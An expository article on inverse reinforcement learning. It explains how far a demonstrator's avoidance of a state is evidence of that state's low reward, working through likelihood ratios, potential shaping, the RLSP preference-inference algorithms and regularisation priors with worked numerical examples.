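# What a demonstrator's avoidance of a state reveals about its value

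## How rewards are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries to work out what someone wants from a record of what they do. Suppose the record is a set of videos of a porter carrying parcels across a yard, and nobody in the videos ever walks on one patch of ground, X. A robot taking over the job has to assume something about X before it can plan a route. The ground there may be boggy, or it may be perfectly good but not on the way to anywhere the porter needed to go.

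The *demonstrator* is the person whose behaviour the learner observes. Engineers use demonstrators because goals are hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even putting a peg in a hole takes a fairly complicated scoring rule if the robot has only camera pixels. People walk and drive easily, but they would struggle even more to specify what makes one way of doing either better than another. Recordings of behaviour are cheap to collect, though, and a car manufacturer can get them from its own customers.

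### Reward, return and value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of someone acting step by step in a world that responds. The definitions below follow Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment: where the porter is, what the porter is carrying. In each state the demonstrator picks an *action*, and the action leads to a next state, possibly with some chance involved. A state is *reachable* if some sequence of available actions leads to it from the start with positive probability. The *reward* $R(s,a,s')$ is a number for a single step, and it measures how good it is in itself to go from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. Adding up the rewards along a whole course of behaviour gives the *return*,

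$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, which is at most 1, shrinks the later rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* of a state is the return to be expected from that state onward, under some policy.

A state's reward can easily differ from its value. Standing on wet cement does a porter no harm, but the porter then treads cement into the storeroom and has to scrub the floor, so the patch has zero reward and a low value. A steep step up to the storeroom door is unpleasant in itself but worth taking for what comes after it. Someone who plans ahead chooses by return, so their behaviour is primarily evidence about value, and only indirectly about the reward of any single state.

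### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally, never taking an action when another would bring a higher expected return. Each rejected action then yields an inequality, because the action the demonstrator took must have an expected return at least as high. A reward function explains the behaviour if it satisfies all these inequalities. Typically a great many do, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy.

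A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any observed behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that no further experiment on an optimal demonstrator can rule out this solution. They also prove, for the endless, discounted processes they study, that multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents.

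Ambiguity does harm when rewards that differ in substance fit the same observed behaviour. Gleave and Toyer note that many of the differences between candidate rewards would change the best policy only in states that never appear in the demonstrations. X is such a state, so two candidates can explain every recorded crossing of the yard equally well and disagree completely about X. Amin and Singh propose watching the same person in other environments. If the learner can design those environments freely, a small number of them is enough to recover any non-constant reward up to its units. Closing the porter's usual path for a day might therefore teach the learner more about X than another year of the same videos.

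Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, still call the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour "inherently ill-posed". *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same phrase, with the all-zero reward as its example. Researchers now have more rules for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour. Some methods prefer the reward under which the demonstrator outperforms other policies by the widest margin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a penalty on any reward that makes an action nobody took look optimal. This penalty narrows the choice by assuming an answer to the question about X, namely that whatever the demonstrators didn't do was worse than what they did.

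### The Boltzmann-rational model

Perfect optimality is also hard to believe of people. If the porter goes one way on Monday and another way on Tuesday, in the same conditions, the optimal model can explain it only by an exact tie between the two. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every method needs some model of how behaviour depends on reward, and that for humans the true relationship is very complex. The usual stand-in, widespread in psychology and economics as well as in AI, is the *Boltzmann-rational* model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a person who picks an option $c$ from a *choice set* $\mathcal{C}$, the options among which the person actually chooses. With $G(c)$ for the expected return of an option, the formula is

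$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta G(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta G(c')}}$$

The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks better options. At $\beta = 0$, every option is equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and in the limit the model reduces to Ng and Russell's inequalities.

Now give the yard some numbers. On each crossing the porter has two paths:

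- Path A goes round the patch and has a return of $-4$.
- Path B goes over X and has a return of $-3 + r_X$, where $r_X$ is the unknown reward of X.

The learner knows everything except $r_X$, and $\beta = 1$. If X is ordinary ground, then $r_X = 0$ and

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3} + e^{-4}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

With $\beta = 1$, a porter who has no aversion to X takes path B on 73% of crossings and the worse path on the other 27%. Path B's share would be 52% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99% with $\beta = 5$. These shares depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference between the paths' returns, so doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling every reward. The learner therefore cannot infer both $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards from the crossings, and has to assume one of them.

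Once every choice has a probability, rewards can be inferred with ordinary statistics. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method (2007) multiplies a prior belief about the rewards by the probability of the observed actions under each candidate, which gives a probability distribution over reward functions. Other methods look for the single reward function that makes the data most probable. Gleave and Toyer derive the rule for improving a guess. In the yard, the learner changes $r_X$ in proportion to the observed number of visits to X minus the number the current guess predicts. If the porter takes path B on 50 crossings out of 100 but $r_X = 0$ predicts 73, the guess is too high. The learner lowers it until the prediction is also 50, which happens at $r_X = -1$.

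Behaviour can now be evidence against the all-zero reward. If every step has a reward of zero, both paths have the same return and the model predicts an even split, so a long run of crossings at 73 to 27 is strong evidence against that reward. This evidence comes from the assumption about mistakes, not from better recordings. The pattern of the porter's errors indicates how much better one path is than the other only if people err in the way the formula describes, and Skalse and colleagues observe that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

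An exponential is positive however low the return, so every option in the choice set has some chance of being taken, even if that chance is tiny. Gleave and Toyer value this because a learner can then make sense of clumsy demonstrations, since no sequence of possible actions contradicts the model outright. If path B is available, a porter who crosses often enough will sooner or later walk on patch X, so a long absence from X becomes evidence about its value. The strength of that evidence depends on likelihood ratios. The guarantee doesn't cover options outside the choice set or states that no available action leads to.

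The inference therefore depends in good part on the choice set, the options the person is assumed to have had. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a person walks around a rug to reach a goal. Suppose the learner assumes that the person could have taken any path and chose the best. The walk then excludes every reward under which treading on the rug is good, and every reward under which reaching the goal is bad, since some of the rejected paths never get there. If the person instead chooses between just two paths that both end at the goal, the choice gives no information about the goal. In a demonstration, the learner has to guess what the options were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

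### When one choice follows another

On a longer route the return of an action depends on what the demonstrator does afterwards, and the literature handles this in two ways. Skalse and colleagues reserve the name Boltzmann-rational for the version that scores an action by its optimal return, meaning the return it would bring if every later choice were perfect. In the *maximum causal entropy* version, which Brian Ziebart introduced, the demonstrator seeks return plus a bonus for keeping the choice of actions random. The value of a later state is then

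$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

where $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in state $s$, worked out by the same rule from the states that follow. This "soft" value is never lower than the score of the best action, and it rises with the number of good actions on offer.

The two versions differ at a fork in a road where the left branch leads to two onward routes and the right branch to one. All three routes have a return of 0, and $\beta = 1$. If the branches are scored by optimal return, they are equal, and the demonstrator goes left half the time. In the maximum-entropy version, the left branch is worth $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the right branch 0, so the demonstrator goes left two-thirds of the time. Gleave and Toyer prove the general rule for deterministic worlds without discounting, which is that the probability of a whole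 path is proportional to the exponential of its return. Each of the three equal routes therefore has a probability of one third. In this version, a place with few routes through it gets fewer visits even when those routes have the same return as the others. The porter makes a single choice between two complete paths, so both versions give the same 73%.

### Potential shaping

Even an endless record of a demonstrator who fits the model exactly leaves some rewards undetermined. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the main reason, which now goes by the name of *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and change the rewards to

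$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose path B has two steps, with no discounting and with $r_X = 0$. The step from the gate onto X has a reward of $-1$, and the step from X to the storeroom has a reward of $-2$. If $\Phi(X) = 10$ and $\Phi = 0$ everywhere else, the reward for stepping onto X becomes $-1 + 10 - 0 = 9$, and the reward for stepping off it becomes $-2 + 0 - 10 = -12$. The return is still $-3$. Path A doesn't pass through X, so its return stays at $-4$ and the porter still takes path B 73% of the time. With $\Phi(X) = -10$, the two rewards become $-11$ and $8$, and the return is again $-3$. The porter's recorded choices are therefore consistent with a high reward for stepping onto X and a low one for leaving it, or with the reverse.

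Shaping works because whatever $\Phi$ adds when the agent enters a state, it subtracts when the agent leaves. Only the starting state's value of $\Phi$ remains, and it shifts the total for every path from that state by the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other change except positive rescaling can, unless one knows more about the environment. For demonstrators who make mistakes, Skalse and colleagues proved that both versions of the model determine the reward up to shaping and the redistribution of reward among the possible outcomes of a random transition, provided the average stays the same. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the set of fitting rewards in closed form for the maximum-entropy version. For every assignment of soft values to the states, exactly one reward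 function produces both those values and the observed policy, so there are as many fitting rewards as assignments.

Behaviour alone, then, reveals how much better or worse the whole trip is for going through X, but not the reward for stepping onto X itself. The porter example avoids this problem by assuming that every other reward is known. An extra 10 for stepping onto X could not be offset by a lower reward for leaving, because the learner already knows the reward for that step. $r_X$ can therefore be measured from the crossings.

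### Non-visit and avoidance

If nobody walks on X in the tapes, they establish a *non-visit*, meaning that the state is absent from the demonstrations. *Avoidance* is a non-visit that happened because the demonstrator steered away from the state. The tapes record the non-visit, but avoidance is only one possible explanation for it.

- X may be bad, in itself or because of what follows from crossing it, and the porter goes round it for that reason. This is avoidance.
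- X may be unreachable. If a fence surrounds the patch, the porter never had the chance to turn it down.
- X may be costly to get to. A porter who will not climb a wall with a parcel is rejecting the wall, and may have no objection to the ground behind it.
- The porter may never have considered X, having learned path A on the first day and never looked for another.
- X may be irrelevant to the job, a corner of the yard with nothing in it to fetch or deliver.

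The 73% figure holds only if path B exists, its other drawbacks are known, and the porter has both paths in mind. If any of these conditions fails, the formula compares the wrong options, and the missing visits to X can be mistaken for dislike. When there are few tapes, chance could also explain the missing visits, because a porter with no objection to X still has a 27% chance of taking path A on any one crossing.

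## When a missing visit counts against a state

Suppose the porter knows both paths, path B is open every day, and the tapes show ten crossings, all by path A. A learner can compare two hypotheses about X. If X is harmless, the porter walks on it with some probability $p_0$ on each trip. If X is bad, the probability is a smaller number, $p_b$. A run of $N$ trips without a visit then has probability $(1-p_0)^N$ if X is harmless and $(1-p_b)^N$ if X is bad. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other:

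$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \left(\frac{1-p_b}{1-p_0}\right)^N$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that X is bad by this ratio. The ratio is above 1 because $p_b$ is smaller than $p_0$, and each further trip without a visit multiplies the odds by it again.

When both probabilities are small, $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and the ratio is roughly

$$e^{N(p_0 - p_b)}$$

Here $Np_0$ is the number of visits to expect if X is harmless, and $Np_b$ is the number to expect if X is bad. The evidence comes from expected visits that didn't happen. Suppose the porter would cut across a corner of the yard on 2% of trips if it were harmless and on 0.1% if it were bad. A harmless corner should get two visits in a hundred trips, so if it gets none, the ratio is about 7. If the porter would cut across a harmless corner only once in 10,000 trips, the ratio after a hundred trips without a visit is at most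 1.01, however bad the corner is. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a psychological study of how people learn from things that fail to happen, starts from the same prediction that an absence should count for more the less one expected it.

### Ten crossings without path B

In the yard, a harmless X has $r_X = 0$, and the porter takes path B on 73% of crossings. For the bad X, let $r_X = -5$. Path B then has a return of $-8$ against path A's $-4$, and the porter takes it on only 1.8% of crossings. With $\beta = 1$ as before, the probabilities of ten crossings without path B are

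$$0.269^{10} \approx 0.000002 \quad \text{if } r_X = 0, \qquad 0.982^{10} \approx 0.83 \quad \text{if } r_X = -5$$

The ratio is about 420,000. A learner who began with a 1% belief that X is bad had odds of 1 to 99, and now has odds of about 4,300 to 1, or a probability of 99.98%. (The exponential shortcut is no use here. It gives 1,250, because 73% is not a small probability.)

Most of the change in belief happens early. One crossing by path A multiplies the odds that X is bad by 3.65, which raises the probability from 1% to 3.6%. After four crossings, the probability is 64%. Even if X were much worse, the ten-trip ratio would rise only to about 505,000, so the tapes are strong evidence that X is bad but poor evidence of how bad it is.

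This result depends on three assumptions. The first is that the learner knows which options the porter had in mind. The usual formalism generously assumes that a demonstrator chooses from every possible trajectory, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still does. Even a small chance that the porter never thought of path B would cap the ratio far below 420,000.

The trips also have to be independent once $r_X$ is fixed. Jeon and colleagues state this condition when they combine several pieces of behaviour by multiplying their probabilities. A porter who chose path A on the first morning and has followed habit ever since has made only one choice, though the tapes look the same as they would after ten separate choices. The ratio is then 3.65, and the learner should believe that X is bad with a probability of 3.6% rather than 99.98%.

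The third assumption is the model of the demonstrator, starting with $\beta$.

### How reliable the porter is

The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$, with the same ten crossings and the same 1% prior.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the ten crossings if $r_X = 0$ | Probability if $r_X = -5$ | Likelihood ratio | Belief that X is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | 1% |
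| 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.006 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.00006 | 0.28 | 4,800 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.000002 | 0.83 | 420,000 | 99.98% |
| 2 | 0.0000000006 | 0.997 | 1.7 billion | over 99.9999% |

At $\beta = 0$, ten crossings by path A would happen only by chance, whatever X is like, so they carry no information about it. If the porter were perfectly reliable, a single crossing by path A would be enough to rule out every $r_X$ above $-1$.

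A learner who assumes the wrong $\beta$ can badly misjudge X. Suppose the porter is careless, with $\beta = 0.1$, and has nothing against X. The porter will still take path A three times in a row 11% of the time. If the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, those three crossings give a ratio of 49 instead of the correct 2, and raise the learner's belief that X is bad from 1% to 33%.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove a general form of this. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the model assigns to that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises, but when a person chooses perfectly, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones at any assumed $\beta$. They advise erring on the low side, though this can leave the learner too uncertain. If the porter's true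 $\beta$ is 1 and the learner assumes 0.1, the learner ends at 9% when the evidence warrants near certainty.

It is better to measure $\beta$ than to assume a value. In simulated grid worlds, Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated person four known rewards to pursue, collected five responses for each, and fitted $\beta$ to the responses. Robots that used the fitted value did about as well as robots that had the true one. When the simulated person made many mistakes, they clearly beat robots that assumed $\beta = 1$. In the yard, the learner could estimate $\beta$ by watching the porter on routes where it already knows every reward.

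No value of $\beta$ helps much if the porter's errors don't follow the formula. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew a simulated person's bias, such as short-sighted planning, with learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality did much worse, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving simulation. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even when the learner had its strength wrong. Ghosal and colleagues, however, found that a fitted $\beta$ improves inference even for people with systematic biases. The two results are compatible because Ghosal and colleagues compare the fitted $\beta$ with a default of 1, while *Human irrationality* compares the Boltzmann model with the correct one.

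The likelihood ratio can use any model that supplies $p_0$ and $p_b$, not just the Boltzmann formula. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) uses a model without rewards to infer which places a society of software agents forbids. The observer knows each agent's goal and all the plans that would reach it. Each agent picks a plan at random, after first discarding the forbidden ones if it is complying with the norms. If half of the equally likely plans pass through X and agents comply 99% of the time, each journey that misses X multiplies the odds of a prohibition by 1.99. If no plan passes through X, the factor is exactly 1, so the odds stay the same however many journeys the observer sees.

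The test of the method used a random network of 35 places and agents that broke the norms 1% of the time. An agent that followed the 18 highest-ranked candidate norms found 43% of the permitted plans after one observation and 96% after twenty. But only about 65% of the plans it carried out after twenty observations were permitted, hardly more than the 63% after one. Some of the evidence came from visible punishments, so these figures don't isolate what the agent learned from missing visits.

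### The unbroken vase

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried the inference without any recordings. In their leading example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot has never watched Alice walk around. It can observe only the room as it is on the robot's first day, with the vase unbroken.

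A broken vase stays broken, so an intact one shows, without any recordings, that Alice never walked into it before the robot arrived. Similarly, if X were soft ground that kept footprints, a smooth patch after ten crossings would give the same ratio of 420,000 as ten recordings. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a pristine carpet beside a paved path to the same goal, which suggests that people have been going out of their way to keep off the carpet.

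Only some features of a room are informative in this way. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that keeping a vase intact takes effort, so under most reward functions Alice would have broken it by now. But dust settles on the vase under nearly all of them, so the robot learns nothing from a dusty vase about Alice's attitude to dust.

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It describes Alice's reward by a list of weights $\theta$ on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. For any candidate $\theta$, the maximum causal entropy model gives the probability of each way Alice might have behaved over the previous $T$ steps. The probability of the room's present state $s_0$ is the sum over every past that ends there:

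$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm adjusts $\theta$ step by step to increase this sum, with a prior that discourages extreme weights. The robot then plans with the inferred reward plus a multiple of the reward Alice specified. This method requires a hand-made list of features and complete knowledge of how the room works. Without that knowledge, the robot couldn't distinguish what Alice caused from what would have happened anyway.

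The researchers built several small grid worlds and compared RLSP with three alternatives. The first robot followed only the specified reward. The second was also penalized for any change to the room's features, and the third was also penalized for making states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

| Environment | Specified reward alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost reachability | RLSP |
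|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, with no reward specified | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery, with the full reward specified | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
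| Train that needs a battery, with only the door rewarded | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

A blanket rule against change is a poor substitute for evidence about preferences. In the toy train example, the robot with that rule immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. RLSP instead put a negative weight on broken trains and no weight on the train's location.

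RLSP made some wrong inferences even when the robot succeeded. In the battery worlds, Alice started with two batteries and had put one in the train by the time the robot arrived. RLSP inferred both that Alice wanted the train running and that she disliked having batteries, because the two preferences explain the missing battery almost equally well. The robot still did the right thing, since both preferences favour putting the other battery in the train.

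In the distant vase example, Alice began in a corner of the room, and no sensible route to her goal went near the vase, so $p_0$ was close to zero. An intact vase was about equally probable whether or not Alice cared about it, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase on its way to the door. The inference was right, even though the outcome was bad. The other two robots spared the vase only because they were penalized for disturbing anything.

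With RLSP, the robot did leave the distant vase intact when Shah and colleagues withheld Alice's starting point and had it treat every starting state as equally likely. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest way to the goal would have gone over the vase, so the unbroken vase became evidence about her preferences. This result was lucky, because the evidence came from journeys that Alice never made. In the room with the vase on the robot's route, the same uncertainty weakened the inference, because Alice could not have broken anything from many of the possible starting points.

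### How long Alice has lived there

When the learner has a snapshot instead of tapes, it no longer knows how many trips there were. The assumed number of steps $T$ takes the place of $N$ in the yard example, and an error in $T$ can greatly change the ratio. If the learner assumes ten crossings of a smooth patch X when the porter has made only two, it gets a ratio of 420,000 when the correct ratio is 13.

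Shah and colleagues varied the assumed horizon $T$ while keeping Alice's true horizon fixed. When the assumed $T$ was too short, performance dropped because one or two actions could serve almost any goal, leaving the robot unsure what Alice wanted. When it was too long, RLSP still inferred correctly what to avoid, since a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence of care. But it became worse at inferring what to do, because picking only two apples in 100 steps suggests that Alice barely wants apples. In the battery world, the only past that fitted the observed state was one in which Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in.

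The good result for prohibitions is somewhat suspect because Alice did want the vases intact in these worlds, so exaggerating the evidence could only push the robot towards the right answer. A harder test would use an Alice who was indifferent to the vase and had moved in the day before.

RLSP will also miss some preferences whatever the value of $T$. People want oxygen in the air, but they didn't arrange for it to be there, and it is there in spite of what they do. Shah and colleagues give this as an example of something RLSP would miss.

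### From grid worlds to simulated robots

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a very small world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample likely pasts instead. Their version, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to guess which action led to a given state and another to guess the state before it. With these it can run time backwards from the observed state. Each update of the reward has three steps:

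1. Simulate backwards from the observed state and count the features along the way.
2. Start where the backward runs ended, simulate forwards with a person who has the currently guessed reward, and count the features again.
3. Raise the reward of features that are more common in the backward runs, and lower the reward of those that are more common in the forward runs.

Suppose the current guess is that the user wants the vase broken. The forward runs then include a broken vase. The backward runs can't, because they all lead to a room with a whole one. The update therefore lowers the reward for broken vases. As in the yard, this compares observed with expected visits, but here the program has to simulate both.

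In the original grid worlds, with the hand-made features, Deep RLSP produced the desired behaviour wherever the exact algorithm had. Lindner and colleagues then tested it on simulated robots with many joints, using learned features. From a single snapshot of a running "cheetah", a two-legged simulated robot, Deep RLSP learned to run forwards with an average return of about 4,600, compared with 13,200 for the policy that supplied the snapshot and 6,500 for a cruder method that simply rewards the robot for resembling the snapshot. The cruder method also did better at running backwards, scoring 12,400 to Deep RLSP's 5,700.

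That cruder method has no term for what would have happened anyway. It failed on several of the grid worlds, and at balancing a pole it scored 6 out of 1,000, compared with 303 for Deep RLSP. Rewarding resemblance to the present state is apparently enough to produce a steady run, but it can't distinguish what someone took care to preserve from what was never at risk. The robot experiments don't test that distinction directly, because they all concern which skill to perform. Lindner and colleagues suggest that Deep RLSP could also learn which side effects to avoid, but they didn't test this on these robots.

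Lindner and colleagues report that the backward-running networks were hard to train well. A messy room also may not reflect its owner's preferences, since the owner may want it clean but have been too busy to tidy it. Both algorithms attribute the whole state of the room to one person, but in a shared house each resident is constrained by what the others do. The researchers expect that case to need new algorithms.

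## Why avoidance does not show how bad a state is

After ten crossings by path A, a learner can be almost certain that X is bad. But the tapes are nearly useless for working out whether the porter would lose 5 points or 5,000 by stepping onto X. However many crossings they record, they can put an upper bound on $r_X$ but no lower bound.

### What a hundred trips can show

Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has had no bad outcomes so far. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave them a simple rule in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If an event hasn't happened in $N$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about $3/N$. This *rule of three* works because an event with a small probability $p$ has probability $(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$ of not happening in $N$ trials, which drops to 5% when $Np$ is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend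 the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, rework one of the 1983 examples. Radiologists give 167 patients a new contrast agent, and none has a serious reaction. The upper limit on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, so seeing none in 167 patients is compatible with the new agent being twelve times as dangerous.

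In the yard, the event that hasn't happened is a crossing by path B. If $p$ is the probability of path B, the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ can be solved for the reward of X:

$$r_X = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - 1$$

Putting in $3/N$ for $p$ gives an upper limit on $r_X$, which for large $N$ is roughly $0.1 - \log N$.

| Crossings, all by path A | Upper limit on the probability of path B | Upper limit on $r_X$ |
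|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | −4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | −9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | −13.7 |

Each tenfold increase in crossings lowers the limit by 2.3 points. The limit falls slowly because the Boltzmann formula makes visits to X exponentially rarer as X gets worse. The learner therefore needs exponentially more crossings to detect the difference.

The tapes set no lower limit on $r_X$. Their probability is $(1-p)^N$, which rises towards 1 as $r_X$ falls. Every value below the upper limit therefore fits at least as well as the limit itself, and −20,000 fits very slightly better than −20. If $r_X = -20$, the porter takes path B about once in 180 million crossings, and if $r_X = -20{,}000$, effectively never. A million crossings without a visit favour the lower value by a likelihood ratio of only 1.006. At 50 crossings a day, a porter with $r_X = -20$ would be expected to make one visit in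 nearly 10,000 years. Excluding −20 at the 95% level would take about three times as long without a visit, and that record would still not exclude −22.

These numbers all depend on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a hundred crossings put the limit at about −36 instead of −4.5, because such a careless porter would probably have stepped onto the state by now if its penalty were milder. With $\beta = 5$, the limit is only −1.7. Consistent avoidance by a careless demonstrator is therefore better evidence of a large penalty than consistent avoidance by an expert, provided that the learner knows how careless the demonstrator is.

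A lower limit on $r_X$ requires a visit to X. Suppose the porter takes path B exactly once in 10,000 crossings, by choice and not by tripping. If $r_X$ were below about −13.2, the probability of even one such visit would have been less than 5%, so the single visit shows more about how bad X could be than all the other crossings together. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), a study of agents that are still improving, warns that expert demonstrations alone can't show the experts' intention to avoid dangerous situations. Beginners do make the informative mistakes, but nobody wants to collect that data for the states where a lower limit would matter most.

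### An estimate that never settles

A program that reports a single best-fitting reward has to print some number for X. Under the update rule from the first section, every update lowers the estimate, because the observed number of visits is zero and the predicted number is positive at any finite $r_X$. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same condition from the other direction: maximum-entropy fitting looks for a policy whose average features match the demonstrated ones, and this is equivalent to maximizing the likelihood. No finite reward can match a count of exactly zero for a place the porter can reach. The best-fitting value is minus infinity. (If a fence surrounds X, the predicted number is also zero, and the estimate stays wherever it started.)

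In practice, the program has to stop at some point, and the estimate it prints depends on how long it ran. Suppose it starts at $r_X = 0$ and each update lowers the estimate by the predicted share of crossings that go over X. The estimate is about −7.9 after a thousand updates and about −14.8 after a million. The predicted share doesn't depend on how many crossings were recorded, so these values are the same for ten crossings as for ten thousand.

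Statisticians call this problem *separation*. Logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of known factors. The log-odds of path B in the yard are $1 + r_X$, so estimating $r_X$ is a logistic regression with one unknown. Separation occurs when a factor or combination of factors perfectly divides the yeses from the noes. At least one weight then has no finite best estimate. The simplest case, according to *Bring More Data!*, a study of separation in medical statistics, is a table of two groups by two outcomes with one empty cell. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* cites Albert and Anderson's general result that finite best estimates exist if and only if the data are not separable.

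*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman et al., 2009) gives an example from American elections. None of the black respondents in the 1964 National Election Study supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, so the estimated effect of race on a Republican vote that year is minus infinity. The statistics program R still prints a finite coefficient and standard error, but both depend on how many iterations it runs before stopping. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* warns that estimates from separated data such as these can differ considerably between software packages because their stopping rules differ. The size of such a coefficient is therefore not a reliable measure of how strongly voters disliked Goldwater, and there is the same reason to doubt that a fitted reward for an unvisited patch of ground shows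 how bad that patch is.

### Where a finite answer comes from

The usual fix is to add a prior belief about plausible values, or a *regularizer*, which penalizes extreme values and has much the same effect. Gelman and colleagues propose a prior centred on zero that makes very large coefficients unlikely without excluding them. This prior gives a finite answer for 1964 and would also give one for X. But different priors give very different answers, and we can't tell from the tapes which is right.

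The table below assumes a hundred crossings by path A and a bell-shaped prior for $r_X$, centred on zero. The prior's standard deviation measures how large the learner expected rewards to be, whether positive or negative.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable $r_X$ after the crossings | Average $r_X$ after the crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.1 | −12 |
| 100 | −12.3 | −84 |
| 1,000 | −16.6 | −800 |

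The tapes rule out nearly every value of $r_X$ above −4.5, but how far below −4.5 the learner's estimate falls depends mostly on the prior. A hundred times as many crossings would move the average in the middle row only from −84 to −87. If the learner treats every value of $r_X$ as equally plausible, Bayes' rule gives no answer. Every reward below −4.5 fits the tapes almost perfectly, and that range has no lower end, so the total weight is infinite and can't be scaled to 100%.

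Winkler and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the medical example. Statisticians use several priors that are supposed to add no information. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% limit on the risk ranges from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which of these priors is used. After ten patients, it can be as high as 24%. Winkler and colleagues advise using a prior that somebody actually believes. If the doctors expect the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and are 95% sure that it is no more than five times as risky, the average estimate of the risk falls to 0.022% and the limit to 0.11%.

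They also warn against using the upper limit as a cautious estimate. They became interested in the problem when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Under the rule of three, the false-positive rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. With that supposedly conservative rate, the probability that Casey had the disorder is 1.8%. With the average rate from a prior based on expert advice, it is 5.3%, almost three times as high. If the false-positive rate is assumed to be zero, as observed before Casey's test, she certainly had the disorder.

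A learner can easily make the same mistake with X. The upper limit on the probability of a visit corresponds to the *mildest* plausible penalty. A robot that plans with $r_X = -4.5$ after a hundred crossings makes the most optimistic assumption the data allow, and would cross X to avoid a 5-point detour.

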